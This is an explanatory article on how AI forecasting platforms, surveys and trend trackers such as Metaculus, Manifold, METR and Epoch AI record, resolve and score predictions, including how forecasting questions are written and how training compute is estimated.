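# Forecasting platforms and trend trackers for AI: how predictions are recorded, resolved and scored

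## What forecasting platforms and AI trend trackers do

Forecasting platforms are websites where many people assign probabilities to the same future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Trend trackers repeatedly measure some aspect of AI, such as the computing power used to train new models or the length of tasks a model can finish on its own, by a stated method and publish the results as a series. Forecasters predict how far AI will get by some date, and when that date arrives, platforms often use a tracker's figure to judge whose prediction was closest.

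### Probabilities, medians and ranges

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company will release a certain model by June, and June passes without a release. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it left a 30% chance of no release. A single outcome can only prove a forecast wrong if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Still, a forecast of 40% would have done better on this question. Platforms measure how well a forecast did with a scoring rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. The more probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the better the score.

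Checking whether 70% was the right probability takes many questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that a forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the events they gave that probability happened. Out of 20 such events, the expected count is 14 for a calibrated forecaster and 12 for one whose "70%" events really happen 60% of the time, but luck commonly shifts either count by two. With 400 events, the expected counts are 280 and 240, and luck commonly shifts them by only about ten, so the two forecasters are easy to tell apart. These figures assume that the events are independent, but the outcomes of questions about the same three or four AI companies often aren't. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions on a site resolve Yes, somebody who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated.

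Many AI questions ask for a quantity or a date, so the forecaster spreads probability over the possible values, and the site summarizes the spread with a median and a range. One Metaculus question asked what percentage of Italy's gas storage capacity would be full on May 15, 2026, according to AGSI, a European inventory of gas stores. The combined forecast of 99 people had a median of 54.7, meaning the group thought the true value was as likely to be above that figure as below it. The range, 53 to 56, ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the group saw a one-in-four chance of a value under 53, the same chance of a value over 56, and an even chance of a value in between. The answer was 54.26. An answer of 57 would not by itself have meant the forecast was poor, because outcomes should fall outside a 25–75% range about half the time. A forecaster whose ranges nearly always contain the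 answer is making them too wide.

"Median" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. A site can combine several people's forecasts by ordering them and taking the middle one. In an example from Metaculus, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% give a combined forecast of 60%. Metaculus calls its public combined forecast the Community Prediction, and gives recent forecasts more weight in it.

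### Who produces what

Metaculus is a forecasting platform that rewards forecasters mainly with points. Anyone can sign up, enter a probability and revise it until the question closes. Forecasters stake no money; they compete for places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, for medals, and in some tournaments for cash prizes. The founders are Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist. Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* dates the site's launch to 2016, and in Metaculus (2022) the company announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. In November 2025 Metaculus counted 3,009,077 predictions on 21,138 questions, of which 9,201 had resolved, meaning that their outcomes had been officially decided. The site's accuracy record therefore rested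 on fewer than half of its questions.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price indicates its probability without anyone having to state one. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it sells for 63 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 63%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can expect to profit by buying. Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets with real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana.

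The organizers of an expert panel choose its members, whereas platforms and markets are open to anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute built the panel and surveys it in waves. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because these groups answer the same questions, readers can see where AI specialists disagree with good generalist forecasters, which a single crowd forecast would hide.

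The yearly survey is simpler. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, has run one for 2025 and one for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Respondents answer a fixed list of questions around the start of the year, and the organizers publish the answers and a ranking after the year ends. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* cited a debate at the time about whether AI progress was hitting a wall as its motive, since people who had written down their expectations would find it harder to misremember them.

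Trend trackers collect data on AI rather than asking people for forecasts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on several hundred machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The volunteers set up an organization after a 2022 paper on the growth of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives April 2022 as its founding date and a staff of 13. Epoch AI now keeps a database of more than 3,200 models going back to 1950, and others on chips, data centers and AI companies' revenue. The 2022 report lists a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

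METR, another nonprofit, is best known for its series of time horizon measurements. It times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that each AI model completes with a given success rate, say 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee called the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

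### One question from draft to score

In late 2024, Adam Binksmith of AI Digest drew up the 2025 survey with Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. One of its questions was "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and this one consists of several hundred very hard, original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

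"Best performance" could mean many things, so the question's writers added resolution criteria, which fix what evidence counts, from which source and by what date. Manifold's market of the same title reproduces them. An AI system could use tools, but its computing power could cost no more than the wages of a human doing the same task. The system also had to commit to an answer. The writers excluded results where a model tried many times and the grader kept the best attempt, reasoning that mathematicians don't get that help. If a model had seen the problems during training, its score could be adjusted or thrown out.

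People then forecast the question in three places. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents, of whom 353 answered this question. AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they did not represent the public or AI researchers. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher on FrontierMath than any before it, which gave late respondents a large advantage over early ones.

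Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) opened on December 4, 2024 and was due to close on the last day of 2025. It attracted few forecasters (Metaculus listed 22 in June 2026). Manifold's traders bet on bands of scores, and had to start a second market with different bands when results exceeded those in the first. Survey respondents made their forecasts about a year ahead, while Metaculus forecasters and Manifold traders could keep updating theirs as news came in. A survey forecast and a Metaculus forecast from November 2025 therefore answer the same question, but they are very different tests of foresight.

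Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, measured the results. It keeps all but twelve of the problems private and runs models on the private ones. Each model must submit a small program that returns the answer, and Epoch AI's software checks it. The measurement is not entirely independent, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Binksmith and colleagues, has the problems and solutions except for 50 that were held back. Epoch AI discloses this arrangement on its results page. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also notes that the o3 score given to respondents as a starting point came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final figure came from Epoch AI's testing, which often produces somewhat lower scores.

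Once a measurement is available, someone still has to decide how the question resolves. Lifland made these decisions for the survey and chose its scoring method, and he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. His decision also affected the Manifold market, whose criteria named AI Digest as the resolution source, meaning the body whose figure decides the outcome. When one trader asked whether Epoch AI's leaderboard would settle the market, another replied that the decision was AI Digest's. On Metaculus, by contrast, only the platform's administrators can resolve a question, no matter who wrote it. In June 2026, five months after the scheduled date, the Metaculus page still showed an estimate and no result.

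Finally, AI Digest scored the forecasts. It ranked the respondents who had done well, naming those who had agreed to it, and compared the outcome with a group forecast, the median of all respondents' median forecasts. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project then reviewed the results jointly. The people who wrote the question, measured the answer, declared the outcome and assessed the forecasts all came from these three organizations, which were working closely together. These ties are relevant to outsiders checking the record, though nothing suggests that they biased the result, and the criteria were public throughout.

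### Why forecasts and measurements need each other

Platforms do not have the staff to measure AI themselves. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Running a new model through several hundred mathematics problems, or estimating how much computing power went into training it, takes far longer. Question writers therefore look for figures that somebody else will publish anyway. One Manifold market on events in 2026 has possible answers that depend on Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run, METR's time horizon, the FrontierMath leaderboard and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Another answer depends on what Metaculus forecasters will predict about the arrival of general AI.

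A question that resolves on a tracker's figure also depends on the method behind that figure. If the tracker changes its method halfway through the year, forecasters end up predicting something different from what they agreed to predict. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* allows for this by providing that if METR releases a clear successor to its task suite, of comparable difficulty, the new suite will be used to resolve the question.

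Trackers also depend on forecasts, because a tracker's series ends at the latest model and dating any future level requires a view about what happens next. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the LEAP researchers asked when an AI would manage software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's measure, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, though all three groups had access to the same published series.

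The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They also expected the measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours around September 2027, some years before their median date. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or expected obstacles that had not yet affected the series. Or perhaps many of them answered the two questions separately and didn't check whether the answers were consistent.

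## Writing a question about AI that can be settled

Two people who give 40% and 80% to the claim that AI will soon match human workers may agree about AI and differ only on what "soon" or "match" means, or on which workers count. Question writers try to prevent this by stating beforehand what would count as each outcome. Much of the advice in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* is meant to leave as little as possible to argue over afterwards.

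### The parts of a question

Every question needs an event, such as an AI model scoring 90% or more on a benchmark. The writer should give the unit of the threshold, here 90%, and say whether 89.6% rounds up. The question also needs a resolution source. Metaculus recommends a figure that a reliable body publishes regularly, with a fallback in case publication stops.

When a question names a source, forecasters could be predicting either what the source will do or the fact it reports. Metaculus covers this distinction in a checklist for approving questions. A question about when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organization's behavior, while a question about whether 2021 was the hottest year on record is about temperature, even if it names NASA. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the fact unless the author says otherwise. An AI question should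 make this explicit, because a company and an outside tester can report different scores for the same model.

The deadline should be a calendar date with a time zone, since "within a year" is hard to interpret for someone who finds the question later. Metaculus questions also have an opening date, a closing date for forecasts and an expected resolution date. The expected resolution date is often a guess, so the question's text has to state the deadline. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, because they could alter what people have already predicted.

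Details that would clutter the main text, such as whether unreleased models count, go in the fine print. The title still has to match the criteria, since many readers will read only the title.

Questions about numbers and dates also have an allowed range, the values over which forecasters can spread their probability. Metaculus advises making the range just wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it, and leaving an end open if there is even a small chance of a value beyond it. For example, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a range ending in 2200, and at one point forecasters gave a 2.2% probability to a later date.

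As a final check, Metaculus recommends what it calls Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, after the psychologist who studies forecasting. The writer asks whether someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively what the outcome was. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because a clairvoyant could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know what counts as a goal of its own. For such questions, Metaculus suggests asking several narrower ones that each bear on the subject.

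### Choosing a form

Questions about the same subject can take several forms. The examples below are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions but usually means AI that can do most of what human minds can do.

| Form | What the forecaster enters | An AI question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One probability | Whether OpenAI will claim that GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days of releasing it |
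| Number | Probabilities spread over a range of values | The highest score on a benchmark before 2027 |
| Date | Probabilities spread over a range of dates | When an AI will first pass a given test |
| Multiple choice | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | Which company will develop the first AGI |
| Question group | A separate forecast for each of several related questions | Whether AI will pass a test by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on |
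| Conditional pair | One forecast if some other event happens and one if it doesn't | Whether AI companies will cut spending if a new law passes, and if it doesn't |

Yes/no questions are the easiest to understand and score. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, according to its forecasting guide, so nobody can claim complete certainty. The drawback of yes/no questions is that the resolution depends on one threshold. If the threshold is a score of 90% and the best model reaches 89%, the question resolves the same way as if progress had stopped.

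A numeric question keeps that information, but it becomes less useful as scores on a benchmark approach the maximum. On October 26, 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, to be 96.5, with a 25–75% range of 94.4 to 98.3. With so little room left below 100, the answer can hardly distinguish people who expect rapid progress from people who don't.

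Date questions suit milestones that will probably happen, but at an unknown time. However, they can stay open for decades. A forecaster who confidently predicted 2023 for an event that still hasn't happened gets no final score until it happens or the question's date range ends. A group of questions with yearly deadlines avoids this delay because each question resolves on schedule.

Multiple choice works only when exactly one option can come true, so the list usually needs an "other" option. If several options could come true, the writer should use a question group, where the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.

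In a conditional pair, Metaculus asks for the probability of an event if another event happens and if it doesn't. Metaculus later allowed the question being forecast to be about a number or date, though the condition must still be yes/no. Only one of the two cases can happen, so half of the forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. The difference between the two forecasts is also easy to misread as cause and effect. Suppose forecasters expect faster AI progress if Congress passes a licensing law than if it doesn't. They may think that Congress is more likely to act when progress is already fast, rather than that licensing speeds up AI.

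Some conditional questions have no paired question for the case where the condition isn't met. One on Metaculus is about what the US employment-to-population ratio will be five years after AGI. In October 2026, the median forecast from its 28 forecasters was 39.7%. Such a question needs its own definition of AGI, and if that definition is vague, the answer will be too.

### The "weakly general AI" question

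Metaculus' best-known attempt at a definition is a question it opened on January 18, 2020, about when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The system must pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text as it stood in 2023. The question was still open on October 26, 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters.

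Many people think AI has nearly met the criteria. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met in a February 2026 post, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) presented the same tally as a matter of debate. Each item in the tally has complications.

To meet the first criterion, the system must reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse without knowing whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and the silver prize was for a program they could not tell from a person by text alone. Nobody won it before the contest lapsed, so somebody now has to decide which other tests are similar enough. Mollick credited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with passing an equivalent. A skeptic can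 reply that a judge could unmask most public chatbots by asking for something their developers train them to refuse. A developer could remove those refusals, but the question requires a system that has actually passed.

The next requirement is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are sentences in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting this requirement, which is probably too early, since OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported a Winogrande score below 80%. Later models have done much better, and this is now the least controversial of the four criteria.

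The system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system may see only images of the exam pages. Blockchain.News incorrectly describes the score requirement as 75% accuracy. Mollick named GPT-4 as the model that met the score requirement. But the system's training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams, and developers train large models on much of the public internet. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that no developer would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check how many exams it includes.

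The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple. It was famously hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player must do many things right before scoring any points. The system has to learn the game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Mollick listed this as the one criterion left. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, was also unresolved in November 2025. A current model may well be able to pass the 100-hour version. To show this, a developer would have to connect the model to the game, log its hours of play and publish the result, and would gain little from it.

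All four abilities must also belong to a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialized programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing. Mollick's tally draws on three different models, so it doesn't show that any one system has met three criteria. A newer general model can probably do what its predecessors did, but someone still has to demonstrate that.

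The question can be settled more easily, without a demonstration, if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it can meet the criteria. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Metaculus' current guidelines would not allow the author of a new question to have that power.

### The harder "general AI" question

Later in 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set harder tests, which at least some humans can complete. This question was also open on October 26, 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the Metaculus page from February 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has an older, more complete text.

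The Turing test in Metaculus' question now lasts two hours. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a test is designed well enough to count.

For general knowledge, the system must average 90% across all the subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The older text also required at least 75% in every subject, but the 2026 text doesn't, so forecasts from before and after that change refer to slightly different events. The MMLU requirement is probably the easiest to meet, since a separate Metaculus question about the benchmark, isinlor's *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), resolved on June 20, 2025. For programming, the system must score 90% on the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark.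 Only its first answer to each problem counts, which rules out generating many answers and picking the best.

The robotics task is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use whatever robot hardware it needs, and one satisfactory demonstration is enough. As with the weaker question, one unified system must complete all the tasks.

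The robotics task makes a large difference to what the question measures. An AI that could do every office job would transform the economy, but the question would stay open if that AI could not put a small wheel on an axle. Conversely, none of the tests takes very long, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to run a project for three months. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a rigid system unable to develop new abilities for itself might qualify. In April 2026 its handful of traders put a 76% chance on the criteria turning out too weak. The market resolves on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI.

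*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its literal wording departs from its intent. It adds that a proxy can still be good enough if it is closely tied to what people care about, as news reports are to the result of an election. Montezuma's Revenge, one of the four tasks in the weakly general AI criteria, matters less now that developers have built systems that can do many other things. The criteria may have seemed a good enough proxy in 2020, when it was natural to suppose that a system able to do all four tasks could do much else.

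The Clairvoyance Test doesn't catch this problem. A clairvoyant could see that no developer had demonstrated or claimed the four abilities by a given date. Forecasters would learn whether anyone had bothered to do so, but perhaps not much about what AI could do.

### Leaving the decision to somebody's judgement

A question writer can avoid the proxy problem by letting a trusted person decide the answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that one question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

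Such a question takes little work to settle, and Bostrom can take account of things that no criteria written in 2022 could foresee. But he has to form an opinion and state it clearly enough. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 50% chance that Bostrom would publicly affirm it if it came, should answer about 5%. (This ignores the chance that he affirms it mistakenly.) So the tournament's figures are not probabilities of AGI. Metaculus' checklist advises against questions that depend on a person saying particular words, because people under pressure to make a statement often choose vague ones.

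On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides the outcome. In the "weak AGI" market, the creator, Victor Li, said he would resolve it Yes if he believed AI had reached weak AGI by the end of 2025 and most industry experts agreed. This avoids the problem of untried tests, since Li could accept that a system would pass the Turing test even if nobody had run it. But traders had to predict how he would read expert opinion, which he admitted was a vague measure. One trader refused to accept industry experts as judges and compared them to car salesmen assessing their own cars. Li was also betting on No, because he expected to think that AI had reached weak AGI but doubted that the experts would say so. He was open about this, but it is hard for other traders to trust a judge who has bet on the outcome.

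A third option is to define AGI by the work it can do. In its April 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute based its definition on outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is much closer to what most people care about than an Atari game, but it is also far harder to check. Somebody would have to compare AI with skilled people in hundreds of occupations, and no tracker publishes such a comparison. The institute therefore leaves its panelists to judge whether the definition has been met, and the question resolves when more than half of them agree that it has.

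### Predicting what other respondents will say

When a panel's opinion settles a question, forecasters are predicting other people's answers. Researchers call this intersubjective resolution. It lets them reward accuracy even when no external measurement will ever show who was right. The answers are also easy to misinterpret, as happened with one of the first questions in LEAP, the institute's expert panel.

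The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, released on November 10, 2025, described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise told its readers that experts gave rapid progress that chance. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and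 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 10% = 23%.

Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of his colleagues to exaggerate it. He would also answer 23%, even though he gives rapid progress no chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared error, the first expert should give her average expectation of 23%. If the penalty is the distance between her answer and the result, she should answer 10%, because she thinks that will probably be the result.

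Yarrow Bouchard raised the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025). Bouchard first complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and agreed to add those words to the description of the results. He still defended presenting the figures as probabilities, arguing that the question relied on intersubjective resolution. On November 20, Bouchard added the point about vote shares and compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

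By December 2 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, writing that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will judge the world to be closest to the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another forum writer, titotal, with persuading the institute. The new wording matches the question but can't show how respondents understood it. Some may well have entered their own probability of rapid progress, as the report's readers would have assumed. The mistake affected one question in a long survey, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

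The institute avoided this problem in its April 2026 question about AGI by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The forecast is still about a vote, so someone who expects the panel to be slow to recognize AGI should give a lower probability than they would for AGI itself.

### Turning a vague claim into a question

Suppose somebody claimed in May 2026 that "AI will soon be able to do a full day's work on its own." METR's time horizon is a reasonable proxy. An eight-hour horizon at 80% success corresponds to a working day, and a tracker already publishes the 80% horizon.

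The threshold and deadline should leave the answer in doubt, which is hard to arrange when AI is moving quickly. On April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. A question written that day about whether it would reach three hours by the end of the year might have seemed uncertain enough, but it would have been settled on May 8, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the record doubled every seven months from there, it would pass eight hours in late February 2027, so a question about whether it will do so by March 31, 2027 leaves room for disagreement.

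| Part | Text of the question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours by March 31, 2027? | "Will AI do a full day's work?" would promise more than the criteria deliver |
| Event | METR publishes a time horizon for any AI model | One qualifying model is enough, whichever company makes it |
| Threshold | A central estimate of 480 minutes or more at 80% success | The upper end of an uncertainty range doesn't count, and neither does a horizon at 50% success |
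| Source | METR's website; if METR adopts a clear successor to its task suite, the new suite counts | The question is about METR's figure, so a company's own test can't settle it |
| Deadline | Publication by 23:59 UTC on March 31, 2027 | A model released in March but measured in April doesn't count |
| Fine print | Previews and models with restricted access count; revisions after the deadline don't | The May 2026 record belonged to a preview |
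| Fallback | If METR publishes no qualifying figure by the deadline, for whatever reason, the question resolves No | An administrator never has to guess what METR would have found |

Because of the fallback, forecasters must allow for the chance that METR is slow to test a new model, which has nothing to do with how capable the model is. A writer who wanted more than one probability could ask for the longest time horizon METR will have reported by the same date, with a range from 3 to 40 hours and an open upper end. Neither version covers a full day's work in a hospital or a law office, because METR measures software tasks.

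## How Epoch AI counts models, computing power and revenue

Epoch AI can rarely measure what it counts directly, as METR does when it runs a model on a task, because AI companies keep many details of their training runs, chips and accounts private. It publishes its best estimates, based on technical papers, earnings calls, news reports and satellite images. Some figures come straight from the developer, while others could be wrong by a factor of thirty. A forecaster who extends a series needs to know which kind of figure it contains.

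### Which models get in

A machine learning model qualifies for Epoch AI's model database if it learns from data, has actually been trained and is described in reliable documents. According to the *Inclusion* page, one of the first neural learning systems, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, qualifies, but a purely theoretical work on similar systems doesn't.

Many published trends use a smaller set of "notable" models. A model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

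- it has more than 5,000 academic citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people use it each month;
- it was the best in the world at some task of real interest, which usually means the top score on a recognized benchmark;
- it marked a significant advance in the history of AI.

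Staff can also add a model that they consider just as important.

Whether a model counts as notable depends partly on when it is checked. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2024, set the threshold at 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's public data page still gave that number in July 2026, when the documentation already said 5,000. Citations take years to build up, so a model from 2024 could become notable in 2027 and join the series at its 2024 date. The cost threshold rises as the most expensive model gets more expensive, so once a model has cost $500 million to train, a new one has to cost $5 million to qualify.

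Epoch AI has published two definitions of "frontier model". Its *Records* page defines it as a model that was among the top five by training compute when it was released, but *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. A forecasting question about "frontier models, as defined by Epoch AI" would therefore be ambiguous.

The database has fields for each model's developer, release date, size, training data, hardware, training time, compute and cost, with notes explaining how staff reached the figures. Of the 3,731 models on the *Records* page, 64% have a parameter count, 38% have a figure for training compute and 6% have a cost. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010.

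Epoch AI staff add models almost daily, prominent ones usually within days of release and others sometimes months later. Epoch AI's *Database updates* page says that a compute estimate may come later, after more work. Users can ask the data team questions or suggest missing models. The downloadable file updates every day, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the documentation, not to individual estimates, so forecasters may want to save a copy to show later what the data looked like when they made a prediction.

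### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations, which come to a simple formula for most language models. A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns, and its training text comes in small pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

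training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of training compute. Training on the same text twice doubles the total. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token as a 50-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters.

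The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a different model trains for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization. Its training would use about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

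Epoch AI's *Estimation* page puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. In the illustration, that range would give 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Developers rarely publish their actual utilization, and the database has it for only 63 models, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. The estimate also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one chip but didn't report the precision, which could change the estimate fourfold.

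The two methods can be used to check each other when a developer publishes the inputs for both. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 2 model took 1.72 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilization gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates differ by about 9%.

### When a company discloses neither

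OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI used secondhand reports to estimate how long the training took and which chips it used, then applied the hardware formula.

Sometimes even that is impossible, so staff estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known, and find the compute at which the curve matches the model's score. They repeat this over many benchmarks to improve the estimate, and leave some out to check how much it changes. They also consider what they know about the developer's chip supply.

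This method assumes that the secretive developer gets about as much ability out of each operation as the developers it is compared with. If it can reach the same scores with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI limited this problem by comparing them only with models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so. It also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because it derived them from those scores. A column in the database gives the method behind each figure, so users can filter these estimates out.

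Epoch AI labels its confidence in each model's figures. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | Range | What an estimate of 10^26 FLOP would mean | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilization is missing |
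| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | Some other detail, such as precision, is also missing |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time, as with GPT-4 |

Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence label for its compute, parameters and training data, based on whichever is least certain. A model with an exact parameter count can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because its compute estimate is uncertain.

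### Chip sales

The supply of chips limits how much AI can be trained and used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page on chip sales covers six designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon) and estimates that other designers account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

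Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing each quarter but rarely the number of chips it sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip types, using executives' comments on earnings calls, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. The result depends on that price, so revenue of $10 billion means 400,000 chips at $25,000 each but only about 333,000 at $30,000.

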